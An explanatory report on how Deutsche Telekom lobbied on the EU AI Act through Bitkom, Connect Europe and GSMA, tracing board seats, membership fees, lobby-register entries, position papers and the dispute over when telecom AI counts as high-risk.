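# Deutsche Telekom's lobbying on the EU AI Act through Bitkom, Connect Europe and GSMA

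## Deutsche Telekom's place in the three associations

Deutsche Telekom AG, based in Bonn, is Germany's largest telecommunications company. It belongs to three industry associations that lobbied between 2020 and 2026 on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Bitkom represents the digital industry in Germany. Connect Europe, known as ETNO until recently, represents large European telecom operators in Brussels. GSMA represents mobile operators worldwide.

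Associations lobby largely through position papers, in which they tell lawmakers what their members want. Because these papers give the view of a whole membership, they are weak evidence of what any single member asked for. Deutsche Telekom's part in the lobbying therefore has to be pieced together from the seats its staff hold, the fees it pays, and its disclosures in public lobby registers.

### The company and its use of AI

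In its EU register entry, republished in LobbyFacts' *Deutsche Telekom* (2024), Deutsche Telekom reported 252 million mobile customers, about 200,000 employees and 77 per cent of its 2023 revenue earned outside Germany. Its revenue was €119.1 billion in 2025, according to *Deutsche Telekom AG 2025 AR2*, a summary of its annual report. According to the company, the German federal government held a 28.26 per cent stake at the end of 2025, including 14.20 percentage points through the state development bank KfW. The finance ministry exercises the shareholder rights. The federal government is therefore both a part-owner of the company and, through the Council of the EU, one of the Act's lawmakers, but the lobby registers contain no evidence on whether the stake made any difference.

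Deutsche Telekom both uses and sells AI. The best-documented use in its *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025* is cyber defence, where AI helps security staff analyse around 5 billion pieces of security data a day from about 1,400 sources. The company is also building an "Industrial AI Cloud" with the chipmaker Nvidia. Its compliance web page, *The EU AI Act at Telekom*, also lists customer service and productivity as uses of AI, and reports that an EU-wide review of the company's AI applications found no sign of prohibited ones.

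### The AI Act in outline

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems only under duties such as risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight. Some other systems have only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and most have hardly any duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system in its professional work, has lighter duties, mainly following the provider's instructions and assigning people to oversee the system. Deutsche Telekom can be either. It would be a deployer if it bought software to screen job applicants,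 and a provider if it sold its own AI product to business customers.

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring and the running of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry covers safety components, which are parts that protect people or property and whose failure could endanger them. It includes critical digital infrastructure, so telecom operators had a direct interest in its wording. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including the one on radio equipment. An AI system that is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Act's bans applied from 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Duties for Annex III systems were originally due to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. A few days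 before the first of these high-risk dates, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both.

### Who else belongs to the associations

Bitkom had more than 2,200 member companies when it elected its current leadership (Bitkom, 2025). Its 16-member presiding board, the Präsidium, includes executives from Microsoft, SAP, Samsung, Nokia and Bosch, and from two of Deutsche Telekom's direct competitors, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland. Even the working group on telecom policy includes companies that are not operators. Bitkom's *Telekommunikationspolitik* page lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei alongside Deutsche Telekom among the group's active members.

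Bitkom's members often want different things. Deutsche Telekom's advocacy topics for 2025 include platform regulation and "fair share", the operators' name for their demand that companies generating heavy internet traffic, most obviously Google and Meta, help pay for the networks. On AI, members probably divide between those that mainly sell models and systems and those that mainly buy them, because moving a duty from deployers to providers relieves the buyers and burdens the sellers. A Bitkom paper on the AI Act is best read as a compromise between operators' concerns and those of other members.

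Connect Europe is much more uniform. The companies on its board include Orange, Telefónica, TIM, KPN, Proximus, Telia and Telenor, which all run networks and face broadly similar questions about using AI in them. Some, such as BT and Swisscom, have home markets outside the EU. GSMA's membership is wider. The board that GSMA (2024) announced for 2025 and 2026 has 26 members, including AT&T, Verizon, China Mobile, Bharti Airtel and the African operator MTN. For many of them, a European law on AI can only be a side issue.

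### How a position paper is made

Connect Europe explains how it forms its positions more fully than the other two associations do. Specialists from its member companies start the work in working groups and task forces. Its *Working groups* page lists groups on spectrum, sustainability and data protection, among others, and one on tax that it runs jointly with GSMA. It also has an AI task force, which already existed when the association was called ETNO. ETNO described the task force's purpose as regular policy input on AI legislation.

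A board of company representatives then decides on policy papers. According to Connect Europe's *Executive Board* page, the board meets monthly and is the main decision-maker on external positioning, policy papers and advocacy strategy. The General Assembly, in which every member has a place, elects the board each year. The Assembly is the association's highest authority and decides by consensus or vote, but the page describes its role as setting the overall framework and does not mention a vote on each paper. Members therefore seem to approve a given text mostly through the board.

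Bitkom also works through groups that member companies can join, each with its own small board. Bitkom's *Articles of Association* (2024) commit it to the common interests of its members. A clause in the German original, Bitkom's *Satzung* (2024), also requires balanced representation with special regard to mid-sized and young companies. On paper, this limits how far a company of Deutsche Telekom's size can shape a position to suit its own interests. Bitkom's pages for its working groups list board members and active companies, but not who approves a paper. According to GSMA's announcement of its board, the chair oversees strategic direction, but the announcement does not cover how the association approves its positions.

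### The seats Deutsche Telekom holds

The company's most important representative in this structure is Jakob Greiner, its vice president for European affairs. Greiner joined in 2015, after working as a lawyer for Apple and as an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and leads the group's dealings with EU institutions and trade associations, according to *Jakob Greiner*, a profile by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Greiner sits on Connect Europe's Executive Board, which gives Greiner a say in decisions on its policy papers. The association gives the board's size as 13, although its page lists 14 people. Greiner also belongs to the Administrative Committee, which oversees the budget and advises on staffing.

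A colleague, Valentin Steinhauer, is closer to the lobbying itself as chair of Connect Europe's *Advocacy Working Group*, which coordinates outreach to the European Parliament and the member states and supports the other groups in their contacts with the institutions. Ieva Martinkenaite of the Norwegian operator Telenor chairs the *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, which covers AI regulation and product liability. Deutsche Telekom is thus well placed where Connect Europe approves papers and where it presents them to lawmakers, but it does not lead the group where AI positions begin.

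Deutsche Telekom has also had people at the top of Bitkom for years. Bitkom (2019) announced that Dirk Wössner, then on the company's management board, had been elected a vice-president. Michael Hagspihl, a senior vice president at the company, joined the Präsidium later, and Bitkom's members confirmed him as a vice-president in June 2025. Martin Busch, one of the company's registered lobbyists in Germany, is on the board of the government relations working group, according to Bitkom's *Public Affairs* page. But the eight people who lead the AI working group come from DeepL, SAP, Aleph Alpha, ZF, Sest, BMW, Bosch and Microsoft. That group's page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists Deutsche Telekom only in a selection of active member companies, along with Google, IBM and Nvidia. Active membership would let Deutsche Telekom's staff comment on drafts, but the page does not show whether they did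 so on the AI Act, or to what effect.

Deutsche Telekom's representative at GSMA is more senior and further from the detailed work. Dominique Leroy, the company's management board member for Europe, was elected to the GSMA board for a term ending in December 2026. In October 2026 GSMA elected the next board, which takes over in January 2027.

The associations published their papers on the AI Act, including a joint telecom paper in 2021, under their own names. No known public record shows who drafted which passage. A board seat shows that Deutsche Telekom could influence a paper, and probably that it did not object strongly to the final text, but not that the company came up with any particular request.

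### What the company pays and declares

Deutsche Telekom's payments to the three associations are clearest for Bitkom. The company paid it €343,085 in 2021, €376,833 in both 2023 and 2024, and €399,124 in 2025, about 16 per cent more than in 2021. The Bitkom fee is the fourth-largest contribution the company publishes, behind those to the chambers of industry and commerce (€3.06 million in 2025) and the two big federations of German industry and employers.

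The company does not itemise what it pays Connect Europe and GSMA, and the totals it publishes are hard to interpret. It puts all contributions to trade associations at under €5 million a year. In 2024 the four largest came to €4.94 million, which would leave less than €56,000 for all its other associations combined. That looks too little to cover membership of two international bodies with permanent staffs. Perhaps the total excludes the chambers' dues, or other parts of the group pay the remaining fees.

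Deutsche Telekom also declares its lobbying spending in lobby registers. Its entry in the Lobbyregister, kept for Germany's federal parliament and government, lists between €1.96 and €1.97 million for 2025 and the equivalent of 6.35 full-time posts (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The German figure has declined modestly since 2023, when the company's *Lobbying expenditures 2023 in accordance with applicable transparency rules* put it at €2.27 million. For the EU institutions, *Lobbying expenditures in 2024 in accordance with applicable transparency requirements* gives the most recent figure, €1.7 million for 2024, down from just under €2 million the year before. Both EU amounts are the upper ends of ranges.

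Adding these sums together would give a meaningless total. The company warns that the register figures are not directly comparable, because each follows its own legal definition of lobbying costs. The EU declaration for 2023 also included membership fees, so adding association fees on top could count the same money twice. The German and EU figures may also cover some of the same people. Greiner, for example, is one of the 19 lobbyists named in the German entry and has long held a pass to the European Parliament. All of the figures cover every subject on which the company lobbies, from spectrum to pensions, and none gives a separate amount for the AI Act.

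The digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports these figures from a study by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Meta spent €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. Deutsche Telekom's €1.7 million, which is for a different year, equals about one per cent of the industry total. All three of the bigger spenders are also members of Bitkom.

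### AI in the register entries

The German entry, dated 19 June 2026, includes AI in its general description of the company's lobbying, alongside networks, data protection, digital sovereignty and cybersecurity. It also lists 14 specific legislative projects, including the expansion of fibre networks, the storage of IP addresses, radio frequencies, private pensions and working time, but not the AI Act or the German law implementing it. The 50 memberships in the entry include Bitkom, the industry federation BDI and the standards body DIN, but neither Connect Europe nor GSMA. The EU entry of December 2024 is more useful here because it lists ETNO, GSMA and Bitkom as affiliations and includes AI among the 27 policy files the company targets.

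The missing project is somewhat significant because the German disclosure rules are fairly demanding. According to heise online's *Lobbying*, anyone who submits a written statement to the government or parliament has to publish it, though not every meeting must be disclosed. Deutsche Telekom's entry contains four statements on the 2026 amendment of the Telecommunications Act alone, each 28 to 58 pages long, but none on AI. Bitkom, by contrast, registered the German law implementing the AI Act as a separate project, in the Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2025).

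LobbyFacts lists Deutsche Telekom's high-level meetings with the European Commission between October 2017 and February 2025, and none of the subject lines mentions AI. Some are broad enough that the meetings could have covered it, such as "Digital policy" in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission did not publish meetings with lower-ranking officials until 2025.

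Yet Deutsche Telekom's responsibility report for 2024 lists AI as one of nine central advocacy topics, and the report for 2025 lists it again. In both, the company calls active participation in associations "a central component of our representation of interests". Together with the gaps in the registers, this suggests that the company left most of the formal written work on the AI Act to its associations, although unrecorded conversations with officials could have mattered just as much.

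## 2020 to 2024: from the White Paper to the adopted law

### Two texts from the summer of 2020

The European Commission first set out its plans for regulating AI in a White Paper in February 2020, fourteen months before it proposed the Act. It planned to treat an AI application as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. Connect Europe, then called ETNO, replied in June with *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Deutsche Telekom listed its wishes for Germany's presidency of the EU Council in *Positionen der Deutschen Telekom zur EU-Ratspräsidentschaft Deutschlands* (2020), dated 1 July.

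ETNO accepted binding rules for high-risk AI and called the double test of sector and use "very sensible". It objected mainly to the definition of AI, which it thought could cover any software. It wanted the duties to fall mostly on developers, citing the "polluter pays principle", and did not want authorities to have access to algorithms unless public health or national security was at stake. But it wrote that biometric identification in public spaces should always count as high-risk, if the EU allowed it at all. Its most telecom-specific concern was whether an operator's AI system would count as high-risk if it helped guarantee the quality of a connection sold to a hospital. ETNO proposed counting only the risks that a system poses directly.

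Deutsche Telekom's paper has chapters on spectrum, cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity and competition law, but none on AI rules. It mentions AI four times in passing, and only once in connection with a legal demand, which concerned ePrivacy, the EU's special rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications. Deutsche Telekom argued that AI needs large amounts of data, and that operators should be able to reuse communications data in pseudonymised form, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows for other data. ETNO similarly complained that ePrivacy law "seriously undercuts" the use of personal data for training AI in telecoms.

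Deutsche Telekom's and ETNO's positions also match, more loosely, on liability. Deutsche Telekom wanted the EU's network security directive to impose duties and liability on hardware and software makers, and ETNO wanted liability for AI to move towards the same kinds of company.

Neither match is good evidence that Deutsche Telekom shaped ETNO's reply. All European operators were subject to the ePrivacy rules and bought equipment from the same few suppliers, so they had reason to ask for the same things independently. ETNO's text also came first. Stronger evidence would be an unusual request or distinctive wording that appeared in a company document and only later in an association's paper. Deutsche Telekom also did not lead ETNO's work on AI at the time. Telenor's Ieva Martinkenaite had chaired the task force since at least April 2019, when ETNO welcomed the EU's ethics guidelines. The two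 texts do show different priorities. Although the White Paper was already out, and ETNO and Bitkom (2020) both commented on it, Deutsche Telekom took no position in its own paper on how the EU should regulate AI.

### What ETNO and GSMA asked for in 2021

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The fullest telecom response was the *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, which GSMA dates to 8 November 2021. The table compares its main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

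| Request in 2021 | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI that does not sweep in ordinary statistics | Article 3 defines AI by its autonomy and its ability to infer; the list of techniques is gone | Met |
| Judge risk by context within Annex III | Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people | Partly met |
| Build on data protection risk management | Article 9(10) lets companies combine procedures; the AI duties remain | Partly met |
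| Realistic data quality rules | Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" | Met |
| Protection against attacks that reveal training data | Article 15(5) covers "confidentiality attacks" | Met |
| Mandatory regulatory sandboxes | Article 57 requires every member state to provide at least one | Met |
| Seats for business, researchers and consumers on the AI Board | Article 65 reserves membership for member states; Article 67 adds an advisory forum with industry in it | Partly met |
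| Guidelines three years ahead | Article 6(5) set a deadline six months before the Annex III duties were due | Not met |
| Authorities to demand proof of compliance only on founded concerns | Article 21 requires a "reasoned request" | Partly met |
| Standards bodies, not the Commission, to write technical rules | Article 41 keeps Commission specifications as a fallback, under tighter conditions | Partly met |
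| Relief from keeping documentation for ten years | Article 18 keeps the ten years | Not met |
| A new conformity assessment only if a change makes a system riskier | Article 43(4) requires one after any substantial modification | Not met |
| No high-risk requirements in codes of conduct for low-risk AI | Article 95 encourages voluntary codes based on those requirements | Not met |

The adopted law met four requests, partly met five and did not meet four. This count is a poor measure of influence, because other lobbies made many of the same requests and lawmakers had their own reasons for the changes. Examining the quality of the arguments is more useful.

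ETNO and GSMA made their strongest argument about data quality. The 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete". They replied that nobody can establish that a data set has no errors, and that it is unclear when one is complete. No data set could meet the requirement, so providers could not have complied with it. The adopted wording fixes this problem.

The associations were also right that the proposed definition of AI was broad. Its list of techniques, then in Annex I, included statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, which ordinary data processing also uses. The associations wanted such methods to count only where they extract decisions from data automatically. The adopted definition is close to this, since it depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. It also resolved a related concern, that the Commission could keep extending the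 list. But the boundary is still imprecise, and simple statistical models can be hard to classify.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgement

The arguments on high-risk systems are less consistent. ETNO and GSMA praised Annex III for listing uses clearly, so that companies know their obligations, and worried that later additions would create uncertainty. Yet they also wanted authorities to consider the context of each listed system. For example, they argued that a human resources chatbot that only gives information to applicants should be treated differently from one that makes hiring decisions by itself.

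The distinction is sensible, but a company cannot have both the full certainty of a list and the full flexibility of individual assessment. The two are compatible only if context can remove systems from the list but never add them. The associations would have gained from roughly this arrangement, and lawmakers adopted something close to it. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human assessment, and the provider must document why. A chatbot that provides information would probably be exempt, and may never have been covered, since the hiring entry concerns systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. If it built profiles of applicants for selection, it would be high-risk regardless of who took the final decision.

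ETNO and GSMA also suggested three criteria for judging context: the kind of decision a system takes, the methods it uses, and how transparent it is. Under the second criterion, a self-learning system could be judged riskier than a statistical one doing the same job. That is hard to reconcile with the opening of their paper, where they welcomed a law focused on the use of AI "rather than the technology itself".

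ETNO had changed its position as well. In 2020 it supported the White Paper's cumulative test of sector and use, and in 2021 it welcomed the Commission's decision to drop the test. Bitkom (2021) wanted to keep it and, in its principles for the Act dated 4 August 2021, called for it to be "an essential part" of the law, so the three associations did not always agree.

### Data protection, the AI Board and the timetable

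The associations proposed extending the risk management that companies already run under the GDPR instead of creating a separate system for AI. For a hiring tool, this would avoid some duplicate work. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and an AI system that controls network equipment can endanger people without processing any. Combining the procedures, as the Act allows, avoids the duplicate work and still covers such systems. A study by the law professor Philipp Hacker for the Bertelsmann Foundation, covered in heise online's *AI regulation*, supports the complaint about overlap. It found that many applications subject to the Act's high-risk requirements already fall under other EU laws, including the GDPR.

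In August 2021, Bitkom asked for a committee of experts from business, science and research to assist the AI Board, which coordinates national authorities. ETNO and GSMA wanted business representatives on the Board itself. Lawmakers came closer to Bitkom's request by creating an advisory forum, whose members can give opinions but do not vote with the member states.

The request for guidelines "3 years before entry into force" was badly drafted. EU regulations normally enter into force within weeks of publication, so the Commission would have had to explain the law before it was adopted. ETNO and GSMA presumably meant three years before the duties applied, but even that would have been longer than the two-year transition period for Annex III systems. Four years later, Connect Europe (2025) made the smaller request that technical standards be in place at least one year ahead, as part of the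 campaign that led to the postponement of the high-risk rules.

ETNO and GSMA also asked for some stricter duties. The Commission had proposed protection against attacks that corrupt training data or trick a system into mistakes. The two associations wanted the law to cover attempts to extract training data as well, and the final text does. They also argued that the minimum logging rules would not make the decisions of complex neural networks traceable, and that developers should document all their data processing and mark the source of pre-trained models. An operator that buys AI has an interest in such rules because its suppliers would do most of the work. The rules would also protect people whose data is in the training set.

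### A passage that two papers share

The wording of the November paper is better evidence of contact between the associations than any of its requests. ETNO and GSMA warned that "the sum and overlap of requirements and obligations", together with vaguely defined high-risk applications and legal uncertainty, would create a compliance burden that inhibits AI development. Bitkom had published almost the same long sentence three months earlier. The surrounding passages also match, including the call for "clear and easy-to-handle" requirements and the advice to learn from data protection.

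The shared sentence is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone probably took it from Bitkom's paper, or both papers drew on the same earlier draft. Deutsche Telekom belongs to all three associations and could have passed the text between them. So could Telefónica, whose German subsidiary is in Bitkom, and the associations' staff could have exchanged it without any company's involvement. The sentence is also a general complaint that almost any member would have supported. The two papers differed on the more specific question of the sector test.

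ETNO and GSMA addressed AI again in February 2023, in a reply to BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators (GSMA and ETNO (2023)). BEREC had described six uses of AI in telecoms, which the associations called fundamentally low-risk. Lawmakers were considering whether to add critical digital infrastructure to Annex III, and the associations argued that these AI systems "should not as a rule be categorised as high risk".

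In the same reply, the associations complained that operators often cannot test AI before using it, because the vendor controls the release calendar and pushes updates. They added that operators depend on vendors' willingness to explain how a model works, which operators need to know "for an effective risk assessment". That is a good reason to put more duties on vendors, but it weakens the argument that the systems are low-risk, since by the associations' own account operators may lack the information to check.

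### Bitkom and general-purpose models

Bitkom's early work on the proposal, including worked examples in its 2022 paper *The AI Act*, concentrated on the definition of AI and the high-risk categories. By the time negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission began in June 2023, ChatGPT had shifted attention to general-purpose models, often called foundation models, which can serve many applications. The Commission's proposal had hardly covered them. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, while Parliament wanted providers of every foundation model to analyse risks, reduce energy use and prevent illegal output, among other duties.

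Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a 27-page paper dated 13 July, opposed most of Parliament's list. Bitkom argued that the developer of a general model cannot foresee every way others will use it, and should instead supply documentation and instructions so that companies further down the chain can meet their own duties. It added that lawmakers must not shift the burden onto deployers that lack the necessary data and knowledge. This looks like the compromise one would expect from an association of both sellers and buyers, although it favoured the sellers, who would be freed from the risk duties and would only have to give buyers documentation and instructions.

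Parliament wanted developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. Bitkom called this "unfeasible" because of the quantity of data and the differences between copyright laws around the world. It wanted to leave the matter to copyright law, which already lets companies mine texts and data unless the rightsholder opts out.

Bitkom got part of what it wanted. Under Article 53 of the adopted Act, developers of most general-purpose models have the kind of duties Bitkom had accepted, mainly to provide documentation and to inform companies that build on their models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed above a certain amount of training computation, must also assess and mitigate risks. Bitkom lost on copyright, as developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content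 that is not limited to protected works.

Bitkom was more successful on high-risk systems. It preferred Parliament's filter of "significant risk" to the Council's exemption for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, but opposed Parliament's plan to make providers notify an authority and wait up to three months before using the filter. The Act contains the filter without the waiting period. Bitkom also opposed a new assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Lawmakers kept the assessment but limited it mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance.

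A slip in the paper suggests that companies' drafting can reach publication almost unedited. In a passage on overlaps with the EU's law on online platforms, Bitkom refers to "our AI-powered recommender systems and content moderation tools". Bitkom runs no social network, so the words very probably came from a member that does. Nothing in the paper points as clearly to a telecom operator. The closest is an example of AI that matches callers with customer service agents, which resembles one in the ETNO-GSMA paper, but many kinds of company run call centres.

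### The letters of 2023

Deutsche Telekom's clearest public intervention was its chief executive's signature on an open letter against Parliament's version of the Act. Business leaders published the letter on 30 June 2023, according to Shin (2023), *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*. The signatories listed in the German text, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission* (2023), include Deutsche Telekom's Timotheus Höttges, the heads of Orange, Siemens and Renault, the founders of the French AI developer Mistral, and Bitkom's former president Achim Berg. Hacker, the law professor who later studied the Act's overlaps, also signed.

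The signatories objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of how they were used, and warned that innovative companies would leave Europe. They wanted the law to state only broad principles, and an EU-level expert body to apply and keep adapting them. They accepted that lawmakers should consider transparency in model development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release.

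Höttges signed as chief executive, and the trade press treated the letter as the company's position, for example in TelecomTV's *DT and Orange join protest against Europe's planned AI rules*. The letter is therefore better evidence of what Deutsche Telekom wanted than any association paper, although it had more than 150 signatories and doesn't show who wrote which parts. It mostly argued for lighter rules for model developers, whereas the telecom associations ETNO and GSMA had complained four months earlier that AI vendors tell operators too little. A company that mainly buys AI could reasonably hold both views if it expected lighter rules to produce more European suppliers.

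Two weeks after the letter, Bitkom cited it in its negotiating paper as support for a law without specific requirements for foundation models. Bitkom described the signatories as European "users of AI", although some of them were developers.

Bitkom, ETNO and GSMA did not sign BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), which 15 industry groups issued on 29 September. Of the three, only Bitkom joined a statement of 23 November by 33 digital industry representatives, organised around the Brussels federation DIGITALEUROPE. By then, France, Germany and Italy were pushing for foundation models to be covered by codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*.

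DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) backed governments that wanted to limit the rules for these models to transparency. It also argued that existing copyright law could help with AI, and that nobody could measure which models were "very capable" or "high-impact". Lawmakers still set a threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can contest this.

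### GSMA's account of the negotiations

In 2024, after the Act's adoption, GSMA summarised it for mobile operators in a short *Policy Guide*. GSMA wrote that it and its European members "were actively engaged during negotiations", but did not name any company, meeting or amendment. It also listed five lessons for future lobbying: associations should set clear goals for their sector, bring technical experts and ready-made use cases, adapt as the technology changes, build in privacy and ethics from the start, and understand what the lawmaking body wants.

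The advice about use cases fits what the associations had done, from the hospital connection of 2020 to the hiring chatbot of 2021. But GSMA did not claim success on its main concern, which was keeping AI uses specific to mobile operators out of the high-risk category. It still insisted that the EU had to do this, while its own summary listed safety components in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk.

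The guide also contains outdated material from earlier drafts of the Act. GSMA described an exception for AI that is "purely accessory" to human decisions, but this was the Council's 2022 wording, not the test in Article 6(3). An operator relying on the guide could have misjudged which of its systems were exempt. GSMA also gave the lowest tier of fines as up to 1.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, while the adopted Act sets it at up to 1 per cent.

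## 2024 to 2026: which telecom AI counts as high-risk, and who supervises it in Germany

### The entry on digital infrastructure

The most important Annex III entry for a telecom operator covers safety components in critical infrastructure. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only roads and utilities. The Council's December 2022 position added critical digital infrastructure, Parliament included it in June 2023, and it stayed in the adopted law. The Act takes the term from an EU directive on the resilience of critical entities, whose list of digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks, data centres and cloud services. The duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

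An operator's AI that runs in a network is therefore high-risk only if it is also a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines this as either a component that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety.

Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. The recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

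This left room for doubt. In TM Forum's *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act?*, Kimberly Wells of the law firm Bird & Bird warned that operators "may well find themselves deploying high risk systems", because they use AI for network optimisation and security. Recital 55 made it unlikely that tools used only for security would count as high-risk, but a recital only helps interpret a law and cannot override its articles.

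### The argument of October 2025

In 2024, the GSMA insisted that operators' own uses of AI stay out of the high-risk category. Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) made a legal argument for this demand in a joint reply to the Commission's plans for simplifying digital law. The reply covers AI only in roughly its last quarter, after ePrivacy, data law and cybersecurity. In that section, the associations also asked for a one-year delay of the high-risk rules.

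Their argument depends on the difference between safety and security. Safety means avoiding harm to people and property. Security, for which they cite the EU's network security directive, means keeping systems available and data intact and confidential. AI that blocks a cyberattack or keeps a network running serves security or operations, so in their view it should not count as a safety component unless it also has a direct safety role. They wanted the law to define the term more precisely, and to leave out components designed solely to prevent:

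- indirect or consequential damage, which does not result directly from a product's failure;
- non-physical damage, such as moral harm or infringements of rights;
- damage caused by third parties, including through intermediation services.

They warned that without clearer rules, standards bodies and national authorities would interpret the Act inconsistently, and companies would have less reason to develop AI security tools for networks.

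The distinction is reasonable, but the exclusions don't fit the Act's definition very well. They concern what a component is designed to prevent, whereas half of the definition concerns what happens when it fails. AI that only routes traffic isn't designed to prevent any harm, so none of the three exclusions clearly covers it. The third exclusion is also very broad. A camera system that detects arsonists at a telephone exchange is meant to prevent damage by third parties, yet it protects the building and its staff about as directly as a fire alarm does.

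The associations quoted Recital 55 in a footnote but stopped just before its sentence on cybersecurity. That sentence would have supported their argument and also shown that the law already contained much of what they were asking for on networks.

The paper does not show what Deutsche Telekom contributed to it. The company had another possible route to the Commission through the AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments to prepare for the Act, which it was one of the first operators to sign. Orange, which also signed, told TM Forum that the pact gave it a direct link to the Commission on questions such as classifying high-risk uses. There is no evidence that Deutsche Telekom used the pact in this way.

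### Three test cases

If an AI fire alarm in a data centre fails, people may die and the building may burn down. The alarm is clearly a safety component under both halves of the definition, under Recital 55 and under the associations' own test.

An AI intrusion detector in an operator's network is almost as easy to classify. It protects data and services, and Recital 55 excludes it as long as cybersecurity is its only purpose. Its classification could change if the same system also controlled door locks or cooling in a data centre, since a mistake could then cause physical harm.

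AI that reroutes traffic during an outage is hard to classify. It is meant to keep the network available, which the associations would call security or operations. But if it makes a mistake, people may be unable to call an ambulance. The associations see that harm as indirect, because the patient dies of a heart attack rather than a network fault. ETNO made the same argument in 2020 about a connection sold to a hospital.

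There are good reasons not to read the rule so narrowly. The second half of the definition covers systems whose failure endangers people, without saying that the danger must be direct. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about the Commission's guidance, under which the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component whatever its stated purpose. Recital 55 covers only systems that the infrastructure can function without, so a rerouting system could escape the rules precisely because the network depends on it, which would be an odd result. Operators also told regulators in 2023 that they often cannot test their vendors' AI before using it, which is a reason for more outside checks.

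The best reply is that EU telecom law already deals with the danger by requiring operators to do what they can to keep emergency calls working, whatever technology they use. But unlike the high-risk rules, it does not require good training data or human oversight of an AI system. Those duties seem worth having for a system that can cut off emergency calls without anyone intervening.

### Routers and phones

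Annex I also lists the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers phones, routers and other products that send or receive radio waves. As with the other Annex I laws, whether AI in these products counts as high-risk depends on whether an outside body must assess the product. This matters to Deutsche Telekom because it sells routers under its own brand, which could make it the provider of any AI system inside them.

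Lawyers at Covington described the dispute on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy. The directive can require an outside assessment of whether a product meets its rules on network protection, privacy, fraud and access to emergency services. A manufacturer can avoid the assessment by fully applying a published harmonised standard, a technical standard that creates a presumption of compliance. On the broad reading, the AI is high-risk even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment, so an intrusion detector in a home router could count as high-risk. On the narrow reading, the AI is high-risk only if no such standard exists or the manufacturer does not fully apply it.

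Under the broad reading, AI that stops hackers could be high-risk, but AI that shuts down an overheating device to prevent a fire would not be, because the directive never requires an outside assessment for that kind of hazard. This is a strange result, and the associations had good reason to object to it. They wanted AI-based cybersecurity components in radio equipment kept out of the high-risk category, preferably through the Act itself and otherwise through guidelines.

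But the same directive weakens their position on emergency calls. One of Inside Privacy's examples of a safety component is smartphone AI that reroutes emergency calls when a network is congested or fails. If that AI is a safety component in a phone, it is hard to see why similar AI in the network should be treated as purely operational.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk classification, and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft sets three conditions for critical infrastructure. The AI must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern the running of the listed infrastructure, and a member state must have designated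 the company using it as a "critical entity". The system must also directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangers or limiting harm. AI that only optimises performance or cost is excluded, as is AI used solely for cybersecurity.

On its AI Act Service Desk, a website with guidance for companies, the European Commission applies this to examples in *Critical Infrastructure*. The data centre fire alarm is high-risk. AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets is not, and neither is cybersecurity monitoring for an electricity grid. These classifications settle the first two test cases much as the associations wanted, and contradict the warning that network optimisation would probably be high-risk.

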